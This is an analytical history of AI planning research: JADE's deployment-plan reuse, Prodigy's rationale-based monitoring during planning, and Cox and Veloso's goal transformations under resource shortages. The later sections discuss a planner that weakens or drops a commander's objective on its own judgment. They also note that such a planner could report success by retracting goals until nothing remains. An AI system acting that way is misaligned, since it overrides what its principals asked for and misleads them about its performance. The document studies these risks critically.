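JADE's documented suggestions are simpler than the changes in the Guam example. The Hurricane Mitch screen shows six suggestions. One is to change the port of arrival and final destination, along with their country codes, to places in or near Honduras. The other five are the prompts, one per goal, to find or build a force module. JADE also suggested similar past plans and modules, reminded users which forces the commander preferred, and prompted them to check the geography whenever they created or copied a module.

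None of these suggestions altered an objective. If the library had no suitable module for temporary bridges, the user could build one, but none of the documented suggestions was for fewer bridges, a later date or a different way to get relief across the river. The abstract of the 1997 paper mentions only suggestions of similar past plans and plausible plan modifications. The combined system therefore advised on plan transformation, and any change to the objective had to come from the user or from whoever issued the mission guidance.

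### A deployment plan in under an hour

The builders' main claim for JADE was that it made planning faster. Mulvehill and Caroli wrote in 1999 that it was meant to cut the time to build a TPFDD from days or weeks to about one hour. The 2001 final report states that a planner can build a preliminary deployment plan, including the TPFDD, in less than an hour.

Neither report supports the figure with a controlled comparison, which would have measured how long similar planners took on the same mission with and without JADE, and how good their plans were. The reports also don't describe any timed session that the figure might have come from.

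The claim also covers only part of the planning. Both reports describe reuse as a quick way to an "80% deployment solution", and the rest could take much longer than the first hour because planners still have to check logistics and transport. The standard military software of the day was not the only alternative, so a fair test would have had to include another tool, TPFDD In An Hour.

Outside evaluators assessed JADE in a military experiment, JEFX 2000. They found that it could produce a detailed TPFDD, given an adequate supply of past ones and an experienced planner. They rated it technically ready for use, but their overall rating and their rating from the military users' standpoint were both inconclusive. The published results do not include planning times.

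Veloso tested Prodigy/Analogy on its own with 1,000 artificial transport problems, each with up to 20 goals, and compared it with the group's earlier planner, NoLimit, which ran on the same problems without past cases. With a limit of 350 seconds per problem, Prodigy/Analogy solved all 1,000 and NoLimit solved 458. On those 458, Prodigy/Analogy was 3.6 times as fast overall, apparently not counting the time spent retrieving cases. Its plans were shorter than NoLimit's for 46 per cent of the 458 problems and longer for 17 per cent.

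This is good evidence that replay reduces a planner's search, but weak evidence about JADE's hour, because a person would spend much of that hour reading old force modules, choosing among them and checking the result.

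## Noticing that the situation has changed during planning

Prodigy/Analogy records the reasons for its decisions so that it can adapt old plans. A similar record is useful during planning because it shows which changes in the world could affect the unfinished plan. Veloso and colleagues (1998) used such a record to decide what Prodigy should monitor. They called the method rationale-based monitoring because it uses the plan rationale, which is the set of reasons for the planning decisions made so far.

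A planner that ignores changes in the world may produce an outdated plan, but it may never finish if it reacts to every change. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Veloso and colleagues wanted to balance sensitivity to change with a stable plan, and acknowledged this work as a forerunner. They considered it impossible to sense every feature of the world, and generally too much work to respond even to every feature the planner knows about.

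During planning, Prodigy monitors only the facts that its decisions depend on. Suppose it plans to fly a medical unit from Oahu to Kauai. The plan depends on the unit being on Oahu and on Kauai's airfield being open. The state may also contain hundreds of facts about ports in Honduras, but Prodigy does not need to monitor them because the decision did not depend on them.

### Which facts to watch

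The state of the world affects several of a planner's decisions, which Veloso and colleagues illustrated mostly with transport problems. When choosing between operators, it makes sense for the planner to prefer one whose preconditions are all already true over one with none yet true. The state also affects the choice of objects, as when a control rule favours trucks already where the packages are.

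The state also determines which subgoals the planner takes on. A precondition that is already true needs no planning. A precondition that covers a whole set, such as having every package in Pittsburgh on a truck, becomes a separate subgoal for each Pittsburgh package recorded in the state.

As Prodigy makes planning decisions, it creates plan-based monitors, which watch facts that matter to the current plan, and alternative-based monitors, which watch facts that matter to options the planner considered but did not choose. Programs that supervise the execution of finished plans had watched the first kind of fact since the early 1970s. Veloso and colleagues started monitoring during planning itself, and presented monitoring alternatives as a novel part of their approach.

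Each class contains three types of monitor:

- A subgoal monitor watches a precondition that the planner could make true by adding steps, such as a truck being at the depot.
- A usability-condition monitor watches a precondition outside the planner's control. A helicopter needs clear weather to land in a city, for example, and no operator can provide it.
- A quantified-condition monitor watches which objects belong to a set, such as the packages now in Pittsburgh.

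When a watched fact changes, the monitor "fires", and the planner can add a subgoal, cut a part of the plan that is no longer necessary, or jump, which means returning to an earlier decision and taking a different option. The table gives the plan transformations that Veloso and colleagues assigned to each change, with examples adapted from theirs.

| Monitor | Change | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
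| Plan-based subgoal | true to false | add or jump | the truck in the plan has left the depot |
| Plan-based subgoal | false to true | cut | someone else has brought the truck to the depot |
| Plan-based usability condition | true to false | jump | fog covers the city where the helicopter was to land |
| Plan-based quantified condition | set grows | add or jump | another package arrives in Pittsburgh |
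| Plan-based quantified condition | set shrinks | cut | someone collects one of the packages |
| Alternative-based subgoal | false to true | jump | a truck that a rejected plan needed is now in place |
| Alternative-based usability condition | false to true | jump | fog lifts from the city that was the first choice |
| Alternative-based quantified condition | set shrinks | jump | the trucks that a rejected plan had to move have gone |

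Before cutting steps from a plan, the planner has to check that they serve no other purpose. The table has no row for a change that makes a rejected option worse, since that gives the planner no reason to reconsider. Prodigy creates monitors only for options it has already considered, so it could miss a change that opens up an entirely different approach.

### Where sensing enters Prodigy's cycle

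Monitoring required two additions to Prodigy's basic cycle. When Prodigy adds a step to the tail plan, it also creates monitors for the facts behind its choice of operator and bindings. At the end of each cycle, after adding or applying a step, it checks whether any monitors have fired. If so, it transforms the plan before testing again whether the goal statement is true.

The user can make Prodigy check for changes less often than every cycle, and Prodigy can take in several changes at once. In this version, each change had to be a simple fact that had become true or false. Prodigy stops planning and sensing once the goal statement is true, so these monitors do not detect changes between planning and execution.

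Cutting or adding planning is fairly simple when the change affects a step in the tail plan. If a missing precondition has become true, Prodigy removes the planning it did for that condition. If a precondition has become false, it becomes a pending goal in the next cycle. Changes that affect the head plan are harder to handle because Prodigy has already worked out the effects of those steps and may have based later planning on them. In that case, Prodigy backtracks to just before it applied the affected step and plans from there.

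To jump to an earlier decision point, Prodigy creates a temporary control rule that overrides its usual depth-first search and selects that point. The rule expires after one use. Because Prodigy already used control rules to guide its search, the new transformations did not require a change to its architecture.

### A newly discovered river crossing

The river problem from the air-campaign domain shows how a quantified-condition monitor works. Suppose Prodigy has to make the river impassable and knows of two crossings that troops could use, A and B. As it plans for them, it also creates a monitor for the set of usable crossings. Two reports then arrive before it has finished:

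| Event | Usable crossings known to Prodigy | Response | Subgoals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | A and B | adopt a subgoal for each | A and B |
| Intelligence reports another crossing, C | A, B and C | add | A, B and C |
| A report states that B is already disabled | A and C | cut | A and C |

When the monitor detects crossing C, Prodigy adds a subgoal for it and keeps its work on A and B. Without the monitor, Prodigy would finish a plan for only A and B and treat the river as impassable, even though troops could still cross at C.

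The report about crossing B has the opposite effect. Prodigy removes the planning it did for B, unless some of those steps also contribute to the plan for A or C. This saves work and, if someone later carries out the plan, avoids a pointless action.

Veloso and colleagues describe the new subgoal as a "goal" that the planner adds, which makes the change sound larger than it is. Both reports leave the top-level goal, to make the river impassable, unchanged. They change only Prodigy's knowledge of what that goal requires, so these are plan transformations. If Prodigy could not deal with crossing C, adding a subgoal for it would not help. Prodigy might also find no other option to jump to, in which case someone would have to change the objective itself. The paper mentions changes to goals only as a refinement of its three transformations, one that Cox and Veloso were investigating separately.

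### The experiments

To measure the effect of monitoring, Veloso and colleagues built an artificial domain in which they could control the length of the plan. The domain is a chain of conditions, `g1`, `g2`, `g3` and so on. To achieve the goal, `g1`, Prodigy needs `g2` and a resource, `a(x)`, where `x` can be any of a fixed number of objects. To achieve `g2`, it needs `g3` and a resource, and so on to the end of the chain, where the last operator has no preconditions. Another operator can supply the resource for any object.

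With three links in the chain and the resource available only for object `x1`, the finished plan has four steps:

1. `O4`, which achieves `g4`
2. `O3(x1)`, which achieves `g3`
3. `O2(x1)`, which achieves `g2`
4. `O1(x1)`, which achieves `g1`

If `g2` becomes true during planning, the first three steps are unnecessary. The experimenters made `g2` true and, at the same time, made the resource available for a second object, `x2`. Prodigy could then switch to the alternative `O1(x2)`, a one-step plan.

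The experiment varied the number of operators in the chain from 1 to 30, with two possible bindings for `x`, and introduced changes after 0, 10 or 20 planning steps. Without changes, planning time rose with the length of the chain. With changes and monitors, Prodigy found a plan sooner. Later changes saved less time because Prodigy had already done much of the planning. The published graph shows curves without individual timings, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size.

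The test was meant to demonstrate alternative-based subgoal monitors, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The resource for `x1` was available from the start, and no operator in the domain removes anything. Once `g2` was true, `O1(x1)` would also have worked, so Prodigy could have reached an equally short plan by cutting its current one. A better test would have made `g2` true only for the second object.

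A second experiment tested whether the plans were correct. The researchers removed the operator that supplies the resource, which turned `a(x)` into a usability condition. The resource was available for both objects at first, but the researchers took it away for `x1` during planning. Prodigy with monitors switched to `x2` and produced a correct plan of the same length. Without monitors, it produced faulty plans that still relied on `x1`.

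The paper lists this experiment under alternative-based monitors, but by its own definitions the monitor that fired was plan-based, because the current plan used the lost resource. Neither experiment tests a case where an initially unusable option becomes usable, like the city where the fog lifts.

Veloso and colleagues report experiments with quantified conditions in several domains, including some air-campaign examples. Prodigy responded correctly to both the new river crossing and the disabled one. Veloso and colleagues give no timings for these examples and do not say how many they ran, so the examples show that the mechanism works on a more realistic problem description, but not how well it would handle a large problem.

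Current systems can make the same mistake as the unmonitored planner. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of AI agents on geographic tasks, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 checked a restaurant at 11:14 and then moved the simulated clock to 12:30. The restaurant had closed in the meantime, but Claude submitted it for a group dinner without checking again.

### What an artificial domain can show

An artificial domain lets researchers vary the length of a plan or the timing of a change while keeping everything else the same. In a real military exercise, they could not easily tell whether a planner finished early because of its monitors or because the problem was easy. However, results from an artificial domain may depend on its simplifications. Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, accepted that researchers can run controlled experiments on complex AI programs, but warned that controlling the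 experiments should not make their results irrelevant.

Cohen quotes Steve Hanks's criticism of experiments in Tileworld, another simple test environment, from a 1993 article he wrote with Pollack. Hanks objected that the agents had at most four basic actions, perfect and free information, and goals that did not interact strongly. He wanted an argument that the aspect under study could be considered in isolation and that the lessons would still apply without the simplifications.

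Much of his criticism also applies to the chain of conditions, where no step undoes another, every report is true, and sensing uses almost no resources. The change is also unusually helpful, since it shortens the solution in the longest chain from 31 steps to one.

The result about faulty plans applies most readily to real problems, because a plan that needs a fact that has become false will be wrong in any domain if nothing informs the planner. The time savings depend much more on the details of the problem. On a real problem, a change might remove two steps out of a hundred, and checking the monitors might take longer than planning those two steps. Veloso and colleagues recognized that sensing could require more resources with many monitors, and were working on ways to prioritize them.

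Their experiments also left out the comparison most relevant to their main idea, which is with a planner that watches everything or starts again after each change. They compared planning with monitors only to planning without them. The benefit of watching selectively would show only in a world with many irrelevant changes, and the artificial domain had none.

*Rationale-Based Visual Planning Monitors for Cognitive Systems* (Dannenhauer and Cox, 2017) filled some of these gaps by adding similar monitors to SHOP, a planner that breaks tasks down into smaller ones. In its simulated blocks world, a block is on fire and the extinguisher is at the bottom of a tower, so SHOP has to plan the removal of every block above it. If the fire goes out during planning, a monitor alerts the planner, which stops planning those removals. When this happened after 10 planning steps, SHOP needed 20 steps in total,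 whatever the height of the tower. Later changes saved less, as in the original experiment. This confirms the pattern in a different planner, though the change tested was again one that made the planner's task much easier.

Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, compared watching selected facts with replanning after every unexpected change. They simulated three robot tasks and had the robot perceive five extra objects or people each time it acted. Their system watched only the facts that linked one step of the plan to another or to the goal, and cut steps that were no longer necessary. Constant replanning took up to a hundred times as much computation, and ran out of time on the hardest version of one task in two of three settings. It produced slightly shorter plans, because a fresh search can find improvements that cutting steps cannot. The experiments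 tested execution rather than planning, but they are the best evidence here that watching fewer facts can save a lot of computation with only a small loss in plan quality.

An earlier paper, *Computing Opportunities to Augment Plans for Novel Replanning during Execution* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2021), covers the case of an unusable option that becomes usable. A robot has to collect documents that are locked in its briefcase. It has no key, so it plans to fetch copies from several rooms. The method identifies having the key as a missing fact that would allow a different action, and checks for it as the robot moves around. If the robot finds the key, it replans. In the single illustrative domain tested, the method took at most about a tenth as long as replanning after every change, with almost no difference in the cost of the actions.

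### Deciding whether to respond

Veloso and colleagues divided monitoring into three stages: creating the monitors, deliberating about a change when a monitor fires, and transforming the plan. Their paper covers the first and third. They were still developing methods for the second and called it a particularly critical question for future work.

The planner clearly has to change its plan if fog closes the only city where a helicopter can land. It is harder to decide whether to switch when a rejected option improves slightly after hours of work on the current plan. Switching might save a step in the final plan but waste most of the planning already done. The table of responses doesn't resolve this decision, and for some changes it lists both an addition and a jump with no rule for choosing between them. The 1998 version also ignored differences in the cost of actions, so it had no direct way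 to compare a short, high-cost plan with a long, low-cost one.

*There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) lists monitoring the environment, assessing alternatives and controlling the agent's own reasoning as separate tasks in managing a plan. A planner that was good at the first but poor at the other two would notice every relevant change and then spend too long on trivial ones.

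One way to reduce this problem is to watch only facts whose failure would matter enough. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats each check as something that has a cost and may be worth paying for. His example is a route from A through B to C, where the road from B to C may be blocked. Checking the road on arrival at B is worthwhile if

*p* × (*v*<sub>early</sub> − *v*<sub>late</sub>) > *c*

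*p* is the probability that the road is blocked, *v*<sub>early</sub> is the value of the best alternative if the traveller learns at B that the road is blocked, *v*<sub>late</sub> is the value if the traveller drives into the blockage, and *c* is the value given up to make the check. With a 10 per cent chance of a blockage and a difference of 5 between the two values, a check is worth up to 0.5.

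Boutilier's full model also allows for false reports and for choosing whether to check now or later. Solving it exactly was impractical even for plans of about three steps, so he approximated the solution by treating each precondition separately. The method needs estimates of how likely each fact is to change and how much each alternative is worth, which Prodigy's domain descriptions did not contain. It also applies to a finished plan during execution, whereas an unfinished plan has no settled value to compare.

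*Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) deals with changes during planning. Its example is a football robot whose best plan is to turn and drive the ball to the goal. The program works backwards through the plan and finds that the plan will succeed as long as the ball is within 10 centimetres. The program can ignore the change if the ball rolls closer, but if the ball rolls out of reach, it updates the affected parts of its search and continues with whichever option now looks best.

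The program therefore switches plans when another plan is better at current costs. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) uses the same kind of backward reasoning during execution to detect when the rest of the plan still works in a changed state, so that replanning is unnecessary.

Updating the search also takes time, during which more changes can occur. Fritz and McIlraith give the example of a plan that takes 10 seconds to find and 8 seconds to update. Fewer changes should occur in 8 seconds than in 10, so the next update might take only 6, and the program eventually catches up. Replanning from scratch takes about as long after a small change as after a large one, so a planner that does this may never catch up.

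Borrajo and Veloso's briefcase robot has a simpler rule. It makes a new plan whenever it finds the key and switches only if the new plan has a lower cost than the rest of the old one. This avoids bad switches, but the robot has to do the extra planning to determine whether the change matters.

These rules compare the costs and values of plans, but none explicitly includes the work that switching plans creates for other people. In a deployment, for example, staff may already have checked the old plan's logistics and transport, and would have to check the new plan's too.

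## Changing the objective when it can no longer be met

Monitors cannot save Prodigy's plan if a third river crossing is discovered and there are too few aircraft to destroy all three. Planners had traditionally responded to new information by refining the plan under construction. In their 1998 work on cases like this, Cox and Veloso argued that the goals often have to change too. They extended a planner to select a suitable goal change automatically, concentrating on changes in the available resources.

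The extended planner then solves the new problem completely. If the goal changes from closing the river to everyone to closing it only to heavy vehicles, the finished plan must close every crossing to them. A partial plan for the original goal might instead destroy two bridges and leave the largest one untouched.

A goal may need to change because of a shortage, or because it has become obsolete even though the planner can still achieve it. For instance, there is little point in securing a town centre once the fighting has moved elsewhere. A shortage makes the planner's search fail, but a plan to secure the wrong town centre would look sound. To detect the error, the planner would need information about why anyone wanted to secure the town centre.

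### The taxonomy

A Prodigy goal has a predicate and arguments, and the planner often has several goals at once. A transformation can change the predicate, the arguments or the set of goals. If the domain description arranges predicates and objects in hierarchies and values on scales, a transformation can replace a goal with one that is more general, more specific, weaker or stronger. Cox and Zhang tested a later interface that let users make these changes themselves.

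The table below follows the taxonomy as Cox later restated it. The examples are made up.

| Transformation | Part it alters | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | predicate | up a hierarchy | `impassable river-1` becomes `obstructed river-1` |
| Specialization | predicate | down a hierarchy | `obstructed river-1` becomes `impassable river-1` |
| Abstraction | argument | up a hierarchy | `at air-ambulance-1 kauai` becomes `at <medical-unit> kauai` |
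| Concretion | argument | down a hierarchy | `at <medical-unit> kauai` becomes `at surgical-team-1 kauai` |
| Erosion | ordered value | down a scale | `beds-ready kauai 80` becomes `beds-ready kauai 50` |
| Escalation | ordered value | up a scale | `beds-ready kauai 50` becomes `beds-ready kauai 80` |
| Insertion | goal set | adds a goal | add `clean-water kauai` |
| Retraction | goal set | removes a goal | drop `road-open kauai` |
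| Substitution | whole goal | across to an equivalent goal | "neither bridge is usable" becomes "bridge A is unusable and bridge B is unusable" |
| Identity | nothing | none | keep `impassable river-1` |

Cox and Veloso implemented several of these transformations in Prodigy, and the rest appear only in the taxonomy. Generalization and specialization are the easiest to examine in detail because Cox later wrote out their preconditions in full.

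The identity transformation leaves a goal unchanged, which lets a planner treat keeping the goal as a decision like any other. Substitution replaces a goal with one that means the same thing, so it is little help in a shortage, because the new goal normally needs just as many aircraft. It could help when the form of a goal doesn't match Prodigy's operators, for example if Prodigy has an operator that makes a single bridge unusable but none that achieves the combined condition.

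A planner can also change a goal by moving along a hierarchy of parts. If it cannot destroy a whole bridge, it might aim to destroy one span. This could be almost as good for an attacker, since a bridge with a missing span carries no traffic, but repairing only one span out of four would be nearly worthless to an engineer who has to repair the bridge. The hierarchy of parts is the same in both cases, so the planner cannot tell from it how useful the smaller goal is.

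Treating goals this way has roots in Ryszard Michalski's theory of learning, which describes problem solving as a series of changes to a body of knowledge. A program that sees one blue truck and concludes that all trucks are blue has generalized in his sense. A red truck would refute that conclusion, but no observation can refute a generalized goal in the same way, so only a person who knows the purpose is likely to notice that the new goal is a bad one.

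### How the form of a goal affects the result

The taxonomy can label the same change differently depending on how the goal is written. Closing a river to heavy vehicles instead of to all traffic is a generalization if the domain has the predicates `impassable` and `obstructed`. If the domain has a single predicate that takes the level of obstruction as an argument, the same change is an erosion, from `blocked river-1 all-traffic` to `blocked river-1 heavy-vehicles`.

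The choice between two predicates and levels of obstruction can still affect whether the planner detects that a goal has been met. With two predicates, an inference rule can add `obstructed river-1` whenever `impassable river-1` is true, so a plan that makes the river impassable also satisfies the weaker goal. If the domain uses levels instead, it needs a rule that each level includes the ones below it. Without that rule, a planner that matches symbols literally could look for `heavy-vehicles`, find `all-traffic` in the state, and keep planning to obstruct a river that is already closed.

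Abstraction carries a similar risk. If `destroyed bridge-a` becomes `destroyed <bridge>`, the new goal could mean that some bridge is destroyed, which is easier to achieve than the original goal, or that every bridge is, which is harder. Prodigy's ordinary variables give the first reading, since any suitable object can fill them, but making a river impassable requires a condition that covers every crossing.

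Moving a goal to a different target takes more than one step in this scheme. To get from `impassable river-1` to `impassable river-2`, a planner can abstract the first goal to "some river is impassable" and then make that concrete with the other river. It could also retract the first goal and insert the second. The result is the same, but abstraction and concretion guarantee that the new target is the same kind of thing as the old one, while retraction and insertion would allow any new goal.

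Cox later also counted some ordinary planning as goal transformation, treating adopting subgoals as a form of insertion and cutting unnecessary planning as a form of retraction. This makes the scheme more uniform, but it hides a difference in risk. If someone else has disabled a bridge, Prodigy can cut its planning for that bridge and the river will still be impassable, but if it drops a top-level goal, somebody does not get what they asked for.

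### From a shortage to a new plan

The river example from the previous section can also show how an automatic change might work. Suppose the report about crossing B was wrong, so troops can use all three crossings. As illustrative numbers, say that destroying A takes two flights of aircraft, B one and C two. The goal then requires five flights, but Prodigy has only four.

Prodigy's basic search can detect that there are too few flights for all three crossings only by trying every combination. It assigns flights to two crossings, finds too few left for the third, backtracks, and tries another assignment. It is quicker to add up what the goal requires and compare the total with what is available.

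Neither test is completely reliable. Adding up requirements is accurate only if they are independent. If one flight could attack A and B on the same trip, the total would indicate a shortage that did not exist. A failed search proves that a goal is out of reach only if the search was exhaustive, and planners often have a time limit on large problems. In Veloso's transport test, NoLimit ran out of time on 542 problems that Prodigy/Analogy solved. If NoLimit had weakened its goals after each of these failures, every change would have been unnecessary.

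Once the planner has found a shortage, it has to determine which transformations apply. In Cox's later formal version, a transformation is much like an operator, with preconditions and a result, except that it acts on a goal instead of the world. Generalization has three preconditions:

- The goal's predicate belongs to the hierarchy, and its arguments are objects of the right type.
- The predicate has a parent in the hierarchy, and the parent is not the artificial top level above all the real predicates.
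- Resources for the current goal are limited in the current state.

Specialization, by contrast, requires surplus resources and a predicate that has a more specific child. A planner can therefore make its goal more ambitious when extra aircraft arrive.

Suppose that `impassable` has the parent `obstructed`, and that a river counts as obstructed when no heavy vehicle can cross it. Closing a crossing to heavy vehicles takes one flight. The whole process then runs as follows:

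1. The planner compares the five flights it needs with the four it has, and finds a shortage.
2. It checks the hierarchy and finds that `impassable` has a usable parent, so generalization applies.
3. It replaces `impassable river-1` with `obstructed river-1`.
4. Prodigy plans for the new goal with its normal cycle. It adopts a subgoal for each of the three crossings and assigns one flight to each.
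5. The new goal is true in the resulting state, so Prodigy stops, with one flight left over.

### Choosing among the changes

Generalization may not be the only transformation that applies. In the later formal version, the planner goes through a fixed list of transformations, keeps every one whose preconditions hold, and applies them in order. If it keeps *m* of them and the original goal is *g*, the new goal is

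*g*′ = δ<sub>*m*</sub>(… δ<sub>2</sub>(δ<sub>1</sub>(*g*)) …)

where each δ is one transformation. Insertion is an exception, since it produces a new goal that the planner pursues along with the current one.

This procedure determines which changes are possible but does not compare their results. It also tests all the preconditions before making any change. If a designer gave abstraction the same resource test as generalization, both would pass at the river. The planner would generalize `impassable river-1` to `obstructed river-1`, which already solves the problem, and then abstract it to `obstructed <river>`. Prodigy could satisfy that goal by closing a small bridge over a stream on the other side of the country. Checking for a shortage again after each change would prevent this, but the result would depend on the order of the list.

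Comparing every possible result would be safer but could take far too long. If the planner can keep, weaken or drop each goal, *n* goals give 3<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, or 59,049 for ten goals. Each combination is a separate planning problem, and some may be hard. The planner can finish a single pass through a short list of transformations, although this method is crude.

A sensible restriction is to change the goal as little as possible. In a later example from Cox, the planner has to build a tower of blocks with three joints and cement each one with mortar, but there is only enough mortar for one. The planner generalizes two of the goals from "stably on" to "on" and leaves the third unchanged, so the tower still has one cemented joint.

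The same approach would improve the plan for the river. The generalized goal covered the whole river, and Prodigy stopped as soon as that goal was met, leaving one flight unused. If it had treated each crossing separately and weakened the goal only for C, it could have destroyed A and B with three flights and used the fourth to close C to heavy vehicles. How much a planner gives up therefore depends on how finely the stated objective is divided.

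The first decision is whether to change the goal at all. Prodigy might be able to switch to another way of destroying a crossing, such as artillery, which would be a plan transformation and would leave the objective intact. Trying every alternative plan first would protect the objective best, but could use up the time in which a weaker goal was still achievable. Cox later called this a hard decision and did not resolve it.

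### Three responses at the river

The comparison below uses the same invented numbers and a few new ones. A column of 2,000 vehicles, 500 of them heavy, is approaching the river. Closing a crossing to heavy vehicles does not slow the light ones.

| Crossing | Flights to destroy it | Flights to close it to heavy vehicles | Vehicles it can carry per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 500 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100 |
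| C | 2 | 1 | 400 |

With four flights, the planner could leave one crossing open, lower the required degree of obstruction for the whole river, or choose a different river.

To leave a crossing open, Prodigy first has to replace its top-level goal of making the river impassable with a separate goal for each crossing, and then retract one of them. It cannot just drop the subgoal of destroying that crossing while the top-level goal stays the same. Veloso and colleagues define a pending goal as any unmet precondition of a step in the plan. The step that makes the river impassable requires the destruction of every usable crossing, so a dropped subgoal would reappear in the next cycle.

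The planner also has to retract the right goal. Dropping B lets 100 vehicles a day cross and uses all four flights. Dropping C lets 400 cross and dropping A lets 500 cross, but either choice leaves a flight unused. A planner that dropped its most recently added goal would choose C, which lets four times as many vehicles cross as dropping B. The goals themselves give no reason to choose B, because each is a condition that is either true or false, and none includes the number of vehicles.

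Lowering the degree of obstruction takes three flights and stops all 500 heavy vehicles. The 1,500 light ones can all cross within two days.

A different river may be the better target. Suppose that `river-2`, farther along the same road, has two crossings, and that destroying each takes two flights. Prodigy can then make that river impassable. The new goal is as strong as the original, but achieving it protects only what lies beyond the second river.

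The best response depends on why the commander wanted the river closed. The next table gives three possible reasons. The town is between the two rivers, and the capital is beyond both.

| Reason for closing the river | Leave B open | Stop heavy vehicles only | Close the second river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep most of the column out of the town for a week | works, since at most 700 vehicles can cross | fails, since 1,500 can cross | fails |
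| Keep heavy vehicles out of the town | fails, since they can use B | works | fails |
| Keep every vehicle out of the capital | fails | fails | works |

All three reasons lead to the same original goal, `impassable river-1`. The commander's reason does not matter while Prodigy has five flights. With only four, the right change to the goal depends on that reason, which the goal does not contain.

### The test on air campaigns

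Cox and Veloso tested the extended planner on air-campaign problems and reported that goal transformations were effective. Cox later ran a similar comparison with towers of blocks to show the same trend in another domain. When there was enough mortar for every joint, a planner that could change its goals did no better than one that could not. When mortar was scarce, the planner with fixed goals achieved less, and sometimes nothing, while the other still scored points by building weaker towers.

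A single tower shows where the advantage comes from. The scoring gave one point for each block and one for each cemented joint, so a tower of four blocks with three cemented joints is worth seven. With mortar for only one joint, the possible scores are:

| Response to the shortage | Tower | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three goals | none, because no plan achieves them all | 0 |
| Retract two goals | two blocks with one cemented joint | 3 |
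| Generalize two goals | four blocks with one cemented joint | 5 |

The first and last rows correspond to the planners in Cox's comparison. The middle row, calculated from the same scoring, would be a stronger baseline. Most of the gain over fixed goals comes from giving something up, which a planner can do without a hierarchy of predicates. Only the last two points come from switching to a weaker goal.

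The result also depends heavily on how the towers are scored. The designers decided that an uncemented tower was worth more than half as much as a cemented one, so building uncemented towers was bound to look worthwhile. If a tower without mortar would collapse and hurt someone, the planner with fixed goals would have made the better choice. The same problem is more serious in an air campaign, because people can reasonably disagree about how much a partly closed river is worth.

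This kind of experiment is good evidence that a planner can detect a shortage, change its goal and complete a plan for the new one. It does not show whether a commander would have agreed to the new goal, because the experimenters fixed the score in advance.

### Changing a goal too early

A shortage may be temporary. Suppose that a fifth flight might return from another mission in six hours. If the planner waits, it may be able to make the river impassable after all, but it loses six hours. Waiting is worthwhile if

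*p* × (*v*<sub>full</sub> − *v*<sub>weak</sub>) > *d*

*p* is the probability that the flight returns in time, *v*<sub>full</sub> is the value of achieving the original goal, *v*<sub>weak</sub> is the value of achieving the weaker one, and *d* is the value lost to the delay. With illustrative values of 10 for an impassable river and 6 for an obstructed one, and an even chance that the flight returns in time, waiting is worthwhile if *d* is less than 2. The resource test for generalization uses none of these quantities. It depends only on the current state, so a shortage that will end in an hour has the same effect as a permanent one.

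Changing the goal back is not always simple. When the fifth flight arrives, the surplus may allow the planner to specialize the goal, but `obstructed` could have several children, such as `impassable` and `closed-at-night`. A transformation takes only the current goal as input, so unless the planner has stored the original goal, it has no information that favors `impassable`. It might generalize `impassable` to `obstructed` and then specialize that to `closed-at-night`.

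If aircraft keep breaking down and returning to service, the planner could switch between the original goal and the weaker one every few hours, and the staff would have to redo their work each time. A designer could prevent this by requiring a larger change in resources to restore a goal than to weaken it. However, the planner would then sometimes keep the weaker goal after the original one could be met again.

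### Losing the purpose

Prodigy's record of reasons stops at the top-level goal, which comes from outside the planner. A goal transformation begins at that goal.

One solution is to give the planner the higher purpose as its goal. If the top-level goal is to keep heavy vehicles out of the town, making the river impassable is only one way to achieve it. Prodigy can instead close the river to heavy vehicles alone, or block the road on the far side, without changing what the commander asked for. The goal transformation becomes a plan transformation, and Prodigy can check the result against the higher purpose.

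This approach works where someone can state the purpose and describe the actions that would achieve it, but both can be difficult. An operator for closing a crossing needs to describe little more than aircraft and bridges, while one for keeping vehicles out of a town has to account for other roads, other rivers and what the enemy might do. A commander may also have several purposes, such as delaying the column, protecting the town and showing an ally that help is on the way, and no single condition covers all three.

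The higher purpose can also become unachievable, and the planner then has the same problem one level up, with no further stated reason to guide the change. Stating the purpose still seems an improvement, because a change of method under a recorded purpose is easier to check than a change to a goal with no recorded reason.

The links that users entered in ForMAT could in principle have supplied some of this information. A link from closing the river to protecting the town would rule out the second river as a substitute. Without such links, the air-campaign planner had only the information its designers had put into the hierarchies and preconditions.

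### What a weaker goal is worth

A hierarchy can show that `obstructed` is weaker than `impassable`, but not how much weaker. Obstruction might keep nine tenths of the original goal's value or none of it. The hierarchy also cannot rank goals that weaken the original in different ways. Closing the river to heavy vehicles and leaving crossing B open are both weaker than the original goal, but neither is a weaker form of the other.

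Wellman and Doyle (1991) had already made a general form of this objection in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. They held that goals, as AI planning usually conceives them, are an insufficient basis for choosing actions. Utilities, which assign a number to each outcome, are more adequate but lack many of the computational advantages of goals. Wellman and Doyle therefore proposed interpreting goals as statements of preference, and found that only some of the common operations on goals remain valid under this interpretation.

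The river example shows why generalization needs particular care. A commander may prefer an impassable river to an open one without preferring an obstructed river to an open one. If friendly forces have to cross the same bridges next week, damaging them might be worthwhile only if it stops the enemy completely. A river that light vehicles can still cross would then be the worst of the three outcomes, because the enemy gets through and the friendly forces' heavy vehicles do not. The planner has moved one step up its hierarchy to a goal that the commander would want to avoid.

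Assigning a utility to every outcome would solve this in principle. The planner could compare the three responses at the river directly, and would keep all its aircraft at home if every weaker goal was worth less than doing nothing. But someone would have to supply utilities for outcomes that nobody had considered before the shortage, and Prodigy's search needs a definite condition to work back from. A smaller step would be to assign values only to the few weaker goals that the planner can move to. For the river, this would take four or five numbers instead of a complete account of what the commander wants.

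Without such a measure, a planner can always succeed by retracting its goals until none remain and an empty plan is enough. If the planner can choose its goals, the proportion it achieves is therefore a meaningless measure of performance, and any fair test has to score the outcome against the original objective. Limits on how far a goal may change would rule out the empty plan, but they would have to differ between objectives. A relief operation might accept 50 hospital beds instead of 80, but half a bridge is useless for crossing a river. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022), in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*, still described goal management by autonomous agents as an unsolved problem.

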